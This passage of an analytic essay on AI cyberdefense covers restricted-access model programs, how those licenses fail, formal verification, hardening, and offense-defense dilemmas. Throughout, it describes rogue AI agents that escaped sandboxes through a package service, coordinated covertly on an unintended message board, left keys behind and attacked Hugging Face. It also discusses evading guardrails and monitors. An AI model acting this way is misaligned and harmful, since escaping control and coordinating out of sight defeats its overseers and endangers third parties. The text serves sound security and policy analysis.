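Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

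Companies using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So for part of the work, defenders needed staff and authority over the code more than they needed the restricted model.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is true, but without the details people have to trust Anthropic's numbers. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public lists of findings and found that they disagreed and didn't add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. VulnCheck still considers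 AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's program and the changes after July

OpenAI had a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which its filters blocked fewer requests from defenders it had vetted. In May it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had fewer guardrails, to vetted people who protect critical infrastructure. It also helped start Patch the Planet, which more than 30 open-source projects had joined, including Python and curl, according to ITPro.

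Guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigation in July. Diana Kelley of Noma Security then complained, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading developer gave incident responders a verified way around guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic did have programs for verified defenders, but defenders had to join first, and few people apply for special access to prepare for an attack they don't expect.

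Both companies then opened their programs to more people and added tiers. OpenAI added them in August to its program, now called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could also build the models into products for their own customers. Anthropic added its tiers in October, and the members of Project Glasswing moved into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

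| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, responding to incidents, checking patches | Individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research on flaws, checking exploits, security testing | Individuals and organizations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organizations |
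| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fit the lowest tier of either program. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days, but the agents in July had administrator access less than 13 hours after their first command. A company that applies on the day of an attack may still have to use an open-weight model while it waits.

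In August, Anthropic also began offering defenders the results of Mythos 5 without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have the model scan their company's code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask it for an exploit. This is probably the cleanest separation of defense from attack so far, because the customer never controls the offensive skill. However, a person who obtained somebody else's code and had it scanned would still learn where the flaws were. The approach also works more easily for jobs with a predictable product, such as a patch, than for chasing an intruder through a network.

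### What the licenses allow

Even the highest tiers don't license a defender to break into other people's computers. Anthropic requires teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It bans some actions for everyone, including denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer until it stops working, and the mass destruction of data. Vermeer's digital vermin would violate the ban on denial-of-service attacks and probably lack the owners' approval.

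The license therefore distinguishes defense from attack by the owner's consent, and lets approved defenders use almost any technique on a machine whose owner has agreed. This is sensible for ordinary security work. But when a rogue AI is running on a stranger's server, a licensed defender is as restricted as a defense-only agent, unless a government authorizes it to act without the owner's consent.

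A government can also withdraw permission to use a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026 because of US export controls, and that Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organizations after the government approved. A defender that depends on a licensed model can lose it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, possibly during an incident.

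### How a license fails

Licensing leaves the model's offensive skill intact and relies on knowing who is using it. A thief with an approved user's account looks like an approved user. To guard against this, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September 1. Anthropic makes organizations replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, though a stolen key might still work for most of a week.

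The risk of theft grows with the number of defenders. If each organization independently has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one of *n* organizations does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 40 percent for 50 organizations, roughly Glasswing's original size, and 87 percent for 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. With 100,000 users, at least one theft a year would be almost certain even if each user's risk were only 0.01 percent.

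A developer can usually recover from the theft of an account, because it can notice strange behavior and shut the account off. Theft of the model's files would be much worse, because the thief could run the model without any filters and nobody could revoke that access.

A dishonest employee on an approved team could misuse the model without stealing anything. They could tell it that a test was authorized, and it would have little way to check. Anthropic asks for background checks in its two higher tiers, but organizations vouch for many of their own safeguards. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do so it can look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

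An access program controls only customers, so it does nothing about a model that goes rogue inside the company that developed it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't need a license, because OpenAI was running its own models with the filters off.

Comparable open-weight models would make the license pointless. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls stop working once a capability is widely available, since no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face's engineers could use GLM-5.2 to analyze an attack without anyone's permission, and an attacker could have used it just as freely. Analyzing an attack is easier than carrying one out, so their use of GLM-5.2 doesn't show that it could match Mythos Preview, but a later open-weight model might match it.

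### Is a head start worth having?

Supporters of these programs mostly accept that the restrictions won't last. Anthropic's case for Glasswing was that defenders would get time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. A flaw that everyone has patched stays patched after attackers catch up, so even a temporary lead can do lasting good.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how long it lasts, and estimates vary a lot. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Counting from the start of Glasswing in April, this would give the first partners a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months. But Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, only a month after Glasswing began, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview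 at finding and exploiting flaws.

These figures measure different things. OpenAI caught up in a month, but it restricted its model too, so criminals still couldn't use it as freely as vetted defenders could. Defenders lose their lead when an attacker can use a comparable model without effective restrictions, whether by downloading it, stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic's estimate comes closer to measuring that lead, but it is a forecast, and the company has an interest in its program looking worthwhile.

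Anthropic normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. With a lead of only one month, attackers could find the same flaws before many software makers had fixed them. A lead of eight months would leave about five months after the deadline for people to install the patches. The head start is therefore useful if it lasts more than a few months, and it would be more useful if maintainers had enough help to use it. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services.

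Giving defenders early access to models helps less if the rogue AI is a developer's newest model. Outside defenders would have only the older models the developer had already released to them, so the rogue would have the head start.

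## Which defensive jobs need no offensive capability?

Access programs try to keep offensive skill away from attackers. Defenders can also choose work that doesn't need the skill in the first place, such as repairing their own software or restoring a damaged server from a backup. Four questions help to sort this work:

1. Could the ability harm someone who has not consented?
2. Does building or testing it require attack skill?
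3. Does it make its owner safer when attacking others?
4. Can it stop a rogue AI that has already spread?

If the first three answers for a defensive job were no and the fourth was yes, that would do much to settle the argument, because people could rely on that job without giving anyone offensive capabilities.

### Proving that a program is correct

The most ambitious candidate is formal verification, proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification of what it should do. Ordinary testing checks a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows.

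Take the flaw in Lunary, the platform where a user could delete another customer's project. The specification might require that, for every user *u* and project *p*:

if *u* can delete *p*, then organization(*u*) = organization(*p*)

To verify the program, somebody also needs a mathematical model of what each instruction does. They then look for a proof that no sequence of requests can break the rule, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms each step. The flawed version of Lunary can break the rule, so no proof exists for it, and the failed attempt would lead an engineer to the missing check. Once she adds it, a proof can rule out every way of deleting another organization's project. It wouldn't rule out reading that project, because the rule doesn't cover reading.

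This used to take too much work for most software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that each line of code typically needs three to ten lines of proof, and that large projects often take years of expert effort. At that rate, a program of 200,000 lines would need between 600,000 and 2 million lines of proof. One of the best-known successes, an operating system core called seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 took years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered.

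AI models are unusually well suited to writing proofs for formal verification because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. He expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, and eleven months later Keles (2026) judged in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it had done so.

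Formal software verification had become more practical by late 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The teams converted existing fuzz tests, which bombard a program with random inputs to try to make it crash, into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

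OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Keles puts the total at a billion lines. Either amount is too much for a person to read, but that isn't necessary if the checker works. OpenNET also reports that the verification attempt exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read data files.

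In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google proved, among other things, that libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal, prevents someone who steals a user's current keys from using them to read earlier messages. This property is harder to specify than the absence of crashes. People guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents searched for the proofs on their own. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

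That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but the trusted lines still fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page, and somebody has to read them critically. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce proofs but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust them.

### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give the example of an AI that had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The AI wrote that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. They also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical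 statements into formal language. The computer accepted 89.5 percent of the translations, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

The formal description of a program can be wrong too. When researchers asked leading AI models to describe real systems in a formal language, the descriptions scored near 100 percent on grammar but only about 46 percent on matching the code. The Anthropic and Google teams reduced this risk by working from the machine code that the processor runs, not from an AI's summary.

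Even then, a proof covers only the situations it describes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's guarantees apply to particular ways of calling each library, on a simulated version of one kind of processor and operating system. They don't cover a program that calls the library differently.

Hardware can also break a verified program. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that data in neighboring rows changes. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this. It also doesn't cover an employee who gives a rogue AI his password, which lets the AI in even when the software works as specified.

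Formal verification also partly overlaps with attack. Constructing a proof doesn't require writing an exploit, but a failed proof is a good way to find a flaw, and a rogue AI could try to verify someone else's program to see where the proof fails. The defender gains a lasting advantage, because once the flaw is fixed and the proof holds, an attacker would waste time looking for another flaw of that kind in the same program.

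Galois, whose business is formal methods, suggests in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may one day stop depending on the race to patch. That is still some way off for large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends lower-risk verification projects on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and other measures that can protect larger programs sooner.

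### Keeping intruders out and removing them

Programmers can prevent many memory errors without proving anything. Memory-safe languages such as Rust generally don't let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in such languages. Programmers don't need to know anything about attacks to get this protection. But these languages don't prevent mistakes in the rules about who can do what, such as Lunary's flaw. Old code also stays unsafe until somebody rewrites it.

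Isolated networks have no connections to the outside world, or only a few that people watch closely. Those few connections are usually the weak point. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes through Artifactory, the service that let them install software. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Vuksan (2026) argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents involved the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that programs depend on. A fully disconnected network can also be breached if people carry files in or out. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, could spread on USB drives.

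When an intruder gets in, the owner can revoke credentials and rebuild machines, as Hugging Face did. Revoking a credential takes no attack skill, but the owner has to know it exists. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning that non-human identities, such as the accounts that programs use, are multiplying faster than existing systems can track.

Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy destroys any rogue AI on it, but a backup may not be clean. A backup of Artifactory, for example, could have preserved the keys that OpenAI's agents had left there.

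Defenders also have to detect intruders. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the United States to invest in AI that learns how a system normally behaves, flags anything unusual and contains the threat. Banks already use similar models to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would train the defensive models on examples of attacks as well as normal activity, so their builders need some of an attacker's knowledge.

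Monitoring can hurt people who haven't agreed to it, since a government could use the same tools to watch its critics. An attacker would also want to steal a monitor that can shut things down. Nouri warns that these systems will sit deep inside critical infrastructure and need strong protection against tampering. Decoys carry less risk of this kind if they stay on the defender's own servers, but researchers had to test theirs by running attacking agents against them.

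Physical protection limits the damage after software has failed. Engineers can fit a water plant with a valve that can't open beyond a safe limit, whatever command the computer sends. They can also keep equipment that crews can operate by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews went to the substations and restored power manually within hours.

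| Job | Could it harm someone who hasn't consented? | Does it take attack skill? | Does it protect an owner who attacks others? | Can it stop a rogue AI that has spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No | Little, though failed proofs reveal flaws | Yes | No, but it leaves the AI fewer machines to enter |
| Memory-safe languages | No | No | Yes | No, but they leave the AI fewer machines to enter |
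| Isolated networks | Rarely | Some, to look for ways through | Yes | Only copies trapped inside |
| Credential revocation | Only by locking out legitimate users | No | A little | It cuts off access, but copies keep running |
| Clean backups and rebuilding | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the owner's machines |
| Monitoring one's own systems | Yes, if someone uses it to spy | Some | Somewhat | It finds copies on the owner's machines |
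| Decoys | Not if they stay on the owner's machines | Some, to test them | A little | They delay copies that attack them |
| Physical protection | No | Some, to test it | Yes | No, but essential services keep running |

Rebuilding comes closest to the ideal, but it works only if the owner is willing to do it. None of the eight jobs removes a rogue AI from a stranger's computer.

### The American guidance of October 2026

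In October, the US government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published advice that relies almost entirely on jobs like these. The title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI of any ability. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models.

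The agencies address "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and gets around the limits its operator set. This definition is close to that of a rogue AI. It excludes agents that a hacker has hijacked, because those are following someone's instructions.

| Stage | Practices | Offensive capability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get staff and procedures ready | None, though testing the controls takes attack skill |
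| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and protect the monitors | None |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyze evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | None |
| Recover | 7. Strengthen containment before restarting agents | None |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | None |

None of the ten practices requires offensive capability, meaning the ability to enter or damage a target against its owner's will. The first does call for attack skill, because the agencies want operators to red-team their controls by having people and AI systems try to defeat them. They add that AI should do this only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it went beyond its instructions. The fourth may also take some attack skill, since an obvious way to test an alarm is to attempt what it is meant to detect.

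Several of the detailed recommendations would have helped in July. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit flaws frequently, to use machines once and then discard them, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody meant them to have. The agencies also tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, which would help prevent a rogue AI from spreading.

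The count is zero partly because *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is written for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. These organizations control the computers the agents run on, so they can switch an agent off without breaking in. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. If a developer followed the eighth practice, a company in Hugging Face's position might get an earlier warning, but it would still have to remove the agents itself.

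In December, CISA issued guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure operators facing AI-driven attacks. The agency wants them to contain intrusions by AI agents faster, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

### How a shield can help an attacker

Most of these jobs also protect an owner who attacks others. This problem is an old one in nuclear strategy, where a missile defense system can make war more likely even though it can't hurt anyone on the ground.

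A missile shield can be much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds interceptors that can stop 100. If its rival launches all 1,000 warheads first, 900 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads before they are launched, the interceptors can stop all 100 that remain for retaliation.

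The rival can make the same calculation, so it may build more warheads or, in a crisis, fire the ones it has before it loses them. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union therefore allowed each side only two missile defense sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Ronald Reagan, who later proposed a much larger shield, acknowledged that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

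A government with verified software, isolated power stations and good backups would similarly have less to fear if it sabotaged a rival's data centers. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries able to withstand AI accidents could eventually overtake those that develop advanced AI first, because they would lose less of its benefit to disruption. He presents this as a reason to invest in resilience, but it could also give a rival reason to worry about who invests first.

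The comparison with missile defense has limits because software is easy to share. Google published its proofs about libsignal, and anyone in any country who runs the same code gets the same protection. If both sides are protected, neither gains much freedom to attack, so sharing removes much of the danger for software. Governments can't copy a guarded power station this way, though they can publish the designs and procedures that make it safe. Protections that are secret or very expensive remain closer to missile defense.

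A rogue AI could also use defensive tools to patch the computers it had taken over. As ordinary software becomes harder to attack, defenders can rely less on breaking into machines that a rogue AI controls.

### Should a defender be allowed to move?

Keeping a defender in one place makes it less threatening. Jervis describes a committee of military experts between the world wars that wanted to classify weapons as defensive if they couldn't move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay. That definition would include fortresses and heavy fixed guns but exclude tanks.

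For AI, a fixed defender would run only on its owner's machines and be unable to copy itself elsewhere. Alarms and decoy servers would pass this test, while digital vermin and hunter/killer AI would fail. The test has some appeal because outsiders may be able to check where a program can go, but they can't check what its owner plans to do with it later.

A system that stays in one place can still attack distant targets. A nuclear missile silo is fixed in the ground, but its missiles can hit targets far away. The models behind the Hugging Face attack stayed on computers under OpenAI's control and sent commands from there. An authority can also refuse to renew the licenses of foreign chips without moving.

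Fixed defenses can also support an attack nearby. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though antiaircraft weapons seem clearly defensive because they can only be used once enemy planes arrive.

The debate about autonomous weapons has a similar problem. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the usual definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action, which includes landmines and missile interceptors as well as weapons that travel. They propose a broad basic definition that people can supplement with more specific terms, so that a purely defensive system doesn't have to follow all the same rules as an offensive one. Mobility could be one of those terms, but regulators would need another for how far the system can reach.

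An owner can limit a defender's reach by sending all its traffic through a gateway that allows only approved destinations. The three American agencies recommend something similar for agents under test. The gateway might reassure other governments if they could inspect it, but less than a fortress would, because the owner can change the list of approved destinations in minutes.

### Could hardening be enough?

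If hardening could keep a rogue AI from doing serious harm, nobody would need to build a hunter/killer AI. Researchers at RAND have hypothesized that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI. However intelligent it is, an AI can't reach a system over a network cable that doesn't exist, or find a memory error in a program that has none.

Safeguards can also make persuasion less reliable by requiring several people to agree. If a rogue AI had a 20 percent chance of persuading any one guard and had to persuade four independently, its chance of success would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Hardening works no matter who is attacking, so it would also protect people from criminals and hostile governments that use AI.

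As AI makes proofs and repairs easier to produce, defenders could also harden far more software than they can today, which would leave a rogue AI with fewer systems to run on.

Even with only a 0.16 percent chance of getting past the four guards at each site, a rogue AI that tried 1,000 separate sites would have about an 80 percent chance of getting into at least one. The guards' decisions also might not be independent, because one convincing forged order could persuade all four. These weaknesses matter most if a single success is enough for catastrophe, as Otto and SammyDMartin warn.

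Computers pose the same problem on a larger scale. If a billion were online and defenders hardened 99.9 percent of them, a million would be left. To leave no more than 1,000, defenders would have to harden 99.9999 percent. Many of the remaining computers would be old devices that can't run a large model by themselves, but attackers found a use for the routers in the KV botnet, which couldn't run one either.

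A rogue AI might not have to break into computers. With money and a false identity, it could rent servers from a cloud company like any other customer, even if the company's software had no security flaws. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and what they are running.

Time is also short, because people will need years to verify or replace the software in power stations, hospitals and factories, even with AI doing much of the work. Hardening is therefore more useful before a rogue AI escapes, or while it still has few copies and computers. If thousands of copies are already running on machines whose owners won't act, hardening the machines around them can slow their spread and keep the electricity on, but somebody still has to stop the copies.

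## Does the same capability make a defender as dangerous as an attacker?

If hardening fails and a defender has to remove a rogue AI from other people's machines, the defender will need many of an attacker's skills. The defender could still be less dangerous than an attacker, because doing harm also requires access to the target, enough compute, the intent to cause damage, and either legal authority or a willingness to act without it. Corsi and colleagues similarly distinguish an AI system's "raw capability" from its circumstances, such as who can use it, how easily people can modify it and which safeguards apply.

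| Part of the power to harm | What a defender has at home | What it has against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The ability to find flaws and track intruders | Almost all of the same ability |
| Access | Passwords, source code and helpful staff | None, until it breaks in |
| Compute | Its own data centers | The same data centers, but the rival may have some too |
| Legal authority | The owner's consent or a warrant | None that the rival recognizes |
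| Intent | Known to the people giving the orders | The rival has to guess |

### What stays at home

Skill carries over best. An AI that can find memory errors in one country's power station software can probably find them in another's.

A defender's access to its own systems hardly helps it attack anyone else's. In July, Hugging Face's engineers could read their own code, revoke their own credentials and rebuild their own machines, but none of this would have helped them break into OpenAI. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, explains that hackers who want to do serious damage to a particular target usually have to enter its network well in advance. They study the network and tailor their code to it, sometimes testing the code on a replica, which makes the code hard to use against anyone else. They can also lose their access. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of cybersecurity,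 points out in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of replies to Buchanan, that the target might change its systems at any moment, even by accident, and make an exploit useless.

This argument was stronger when people had to do all the work. Models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now get through a hardened test network in less than a day. A defender's lack of access to a rival's systems is therefore less reassuring, because the defender could gain access quickly.

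Vermeer suggests that whole data centers might make up for a hunter/killer AI's restrictions, but this depends on his assumption that an AI's capability is closely tied to its compute. If he is right, a defender could be strong enough to beat a rogue AI scavenging for compute but not strong enough to overpower a rival government with its own data centers. The defender would still have the same advantage over a hospital or a small country without data centers. Data centers can also support an attack from a distance, as OpenAI's did in July.

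The law gives a private defender less power to do harm than a government with the same AI. Buchanan notes that companies may not hack back after a breach, while governments can, and can even look around a potential adversary's network before an attack. This limit holds only while the people in charge obey the law, and a thief or a rogue AI wouldn't.

A defender that stays on its own machines has the skill and perhaps the compute to attack a rival, but not the access or authority. If its owner also doesn't want to attack, it is much less dangerous than an attacker with the same skill.

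### When attack and defense improve together

Misuse aside, the spread of a defender's skills does not necessarily help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities in the same software. An attacker benefits only from a "zero-day", a vulnerability that it has found and the defender hasn't.

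Suppose that a program has *N* vulnerabilities, and that one unit of effort finds one of them. The attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. They search independently, so the defender misses a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of whatever the attacker finds. The number of zero-days that the attacker can expect is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table shows the result for a program with ten vulnerabilities when both sides make the same effort.

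| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, better searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about. An attacker that searched twice as hard as the defender would do better for a while, but it would have no such flaws left once the defender had found all ten.

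Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so building the second half adds much more protection than building the first. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the line along Belgium, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

Defenders do better still if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may become more common as people search with similar AI models. If equal effort always turned up the same flaws, the attacker would never get a zero-day.

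The model assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search, but Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that software keeps changing and that repairs can introduce new flaws. They also doubt that most organizations will keep up with attackers, citing a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the model, if the attacker's effort rises from 1 to 9 while the defender's stays at 1, the attacker can expect 8.1 zero-days instead of 0.9. The favorable half of the table is therefore more relevant to Google than to a small water company.

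In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, however much effort both sides add. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires one at each missile and half the interceptors miss, 5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 50 out of 100. Doubling the effort on both sides always helps the attacker, because interceptors get in each other's way when the ship fires too many.

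Fighting a rogue AI could resemble either case. A particular program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender can hope to find them all. Chasing copies of the AI is more like missile defense if the AI can always find new machines to run on. If each hunter misses its copy half the time, doubling the number of copies and hunters doubles the number of copies that escape.

The same arithmetic shows why a rival might worry about a defender AI. Suppose two countries use different software, each with ten vulnerabilities, and each country can find only one flaw in any program it searches. One country builds a defender AI that can find five. If it pointed the AI at its rival's software, it could expect to find 4.5 zero-days instead of 0.9. Even if the country built the AI only to repair its own software, its rival is less safe than before.

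If both countries use the same software, the first can remove much of this worry by publishing a patch for each flaw it finds. Once the rival installs the patches, the first country can no longer use those flaws to attack it. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists disclosing zero-days among the steps a government can take on its own to show that it wants stability.

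### How a defender becomes dangerous

An AI's skill may take years to develop, but the other things that make it dangerous can change overnight. A new government can order a defending AI to attack. Someone who steals a copy of it can use it with different intent and ignore the law. If the AI's own goals are faulty, it might attack without anyone wanting it to.

These dangers are much greater for a defender that is already inside other people's computers. A defender that works only on its owner's networks would still have to break into others before it could carry out a hostile order. A hunter/killer AI spread across foreign networks would already have the skill, access and compute, so only its orders and goals would keep it from doing damage. Buchanan makes a similar point about human hackers. Those who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than an intruder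 with defensive aims would.

Governments do break into foreign networks for defensive reasons. Buchanan describes an operation by the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed in documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Chinese hackers had been breaking into American networks, and the NSA's defenders asked the agency's hackers for help. The NSA's hackers first entered machines the Chinese were using as relays, and then five of the computers from which the Chinese launched their operations. They found source code for new hacking tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use such information to recognize and block attacks.

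Anyone in China who discovered the operation would have found American hackers inside computers used for Chinese operations, and could not have known whether the Americans meant to watch, to prepare for a possible war or to attack the next day. In all three cases, the Americans would have had to get in, stay hidden and learn how the network worked. Buchanan argues that officials in this position have to judge an intrusion by how much they trust the other country, how important the network is and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. If they assume the worst, they may retaliate or try to strike first.

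This is a form of the security dilemma that better security at home can't solve, because part of the defense takes place in the other side's territory. An AI sent to look for a rogue in a foreign data center would cause the same suspicion. It would have to map the network and gain control of its machines, which is also how an attack on the data center would begin. Its owner would have even more trouble explaining its presence if it had entered in preparation, before any rogue AI appeared.

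Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, accepts in Nye and colleagues' roundtable that governments have reasons to break into each other's networks for defense, but he doubts that this leads to war. Governments that discovered serious intrusions had responded with economic sanctions, limited covert action or nothing at all. He also cites war games in which American officials and military personnel avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seemed more effective. Spying may even help keep the peace, since each side learns what the other cares about. An intruder also has a reason not to do damage, because a failed attack can reveal its spying methods.

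Lindsay's evidence is a good reason not to assume that every discovered intrusion will start a conflict, but it is less reassuring about a hunter/killer AI. The restraint he describes comes partly from intruders who would rather keep watching than break something, while a hunter/killer AI has to delete programs and disable machines to do its job. It might also act faster than officials on either side could decide to hold back.

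### Biological defense research

Governments have had a similar problem with defending against biological weapons for decades. To develop a vaccine or a detector, scientists may need to know how an enemy would make a disease deadlier or spread it through the air, and a weapons program needs the same knowledge.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Its first article bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Because this ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

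Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, argues that the ban on equipment has no exception for defense, because it depends on what an object was designed for, not on what its owner intends to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint, he writes, is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that without the stricter wording, countries could have built every component of a biological weapon and called the work defensive.

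On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret American projects that tested these rules:

- **Clear Vision:** The CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb, because it feared that someone was selling the design. The model had no fuse, and the testers filled it with harmless substances.
- **Bacchus:** The Pentagon assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily terrorists could do it. Enemark writes that it produced two pounds of harmless bacteria, in particles small enough to inhale.
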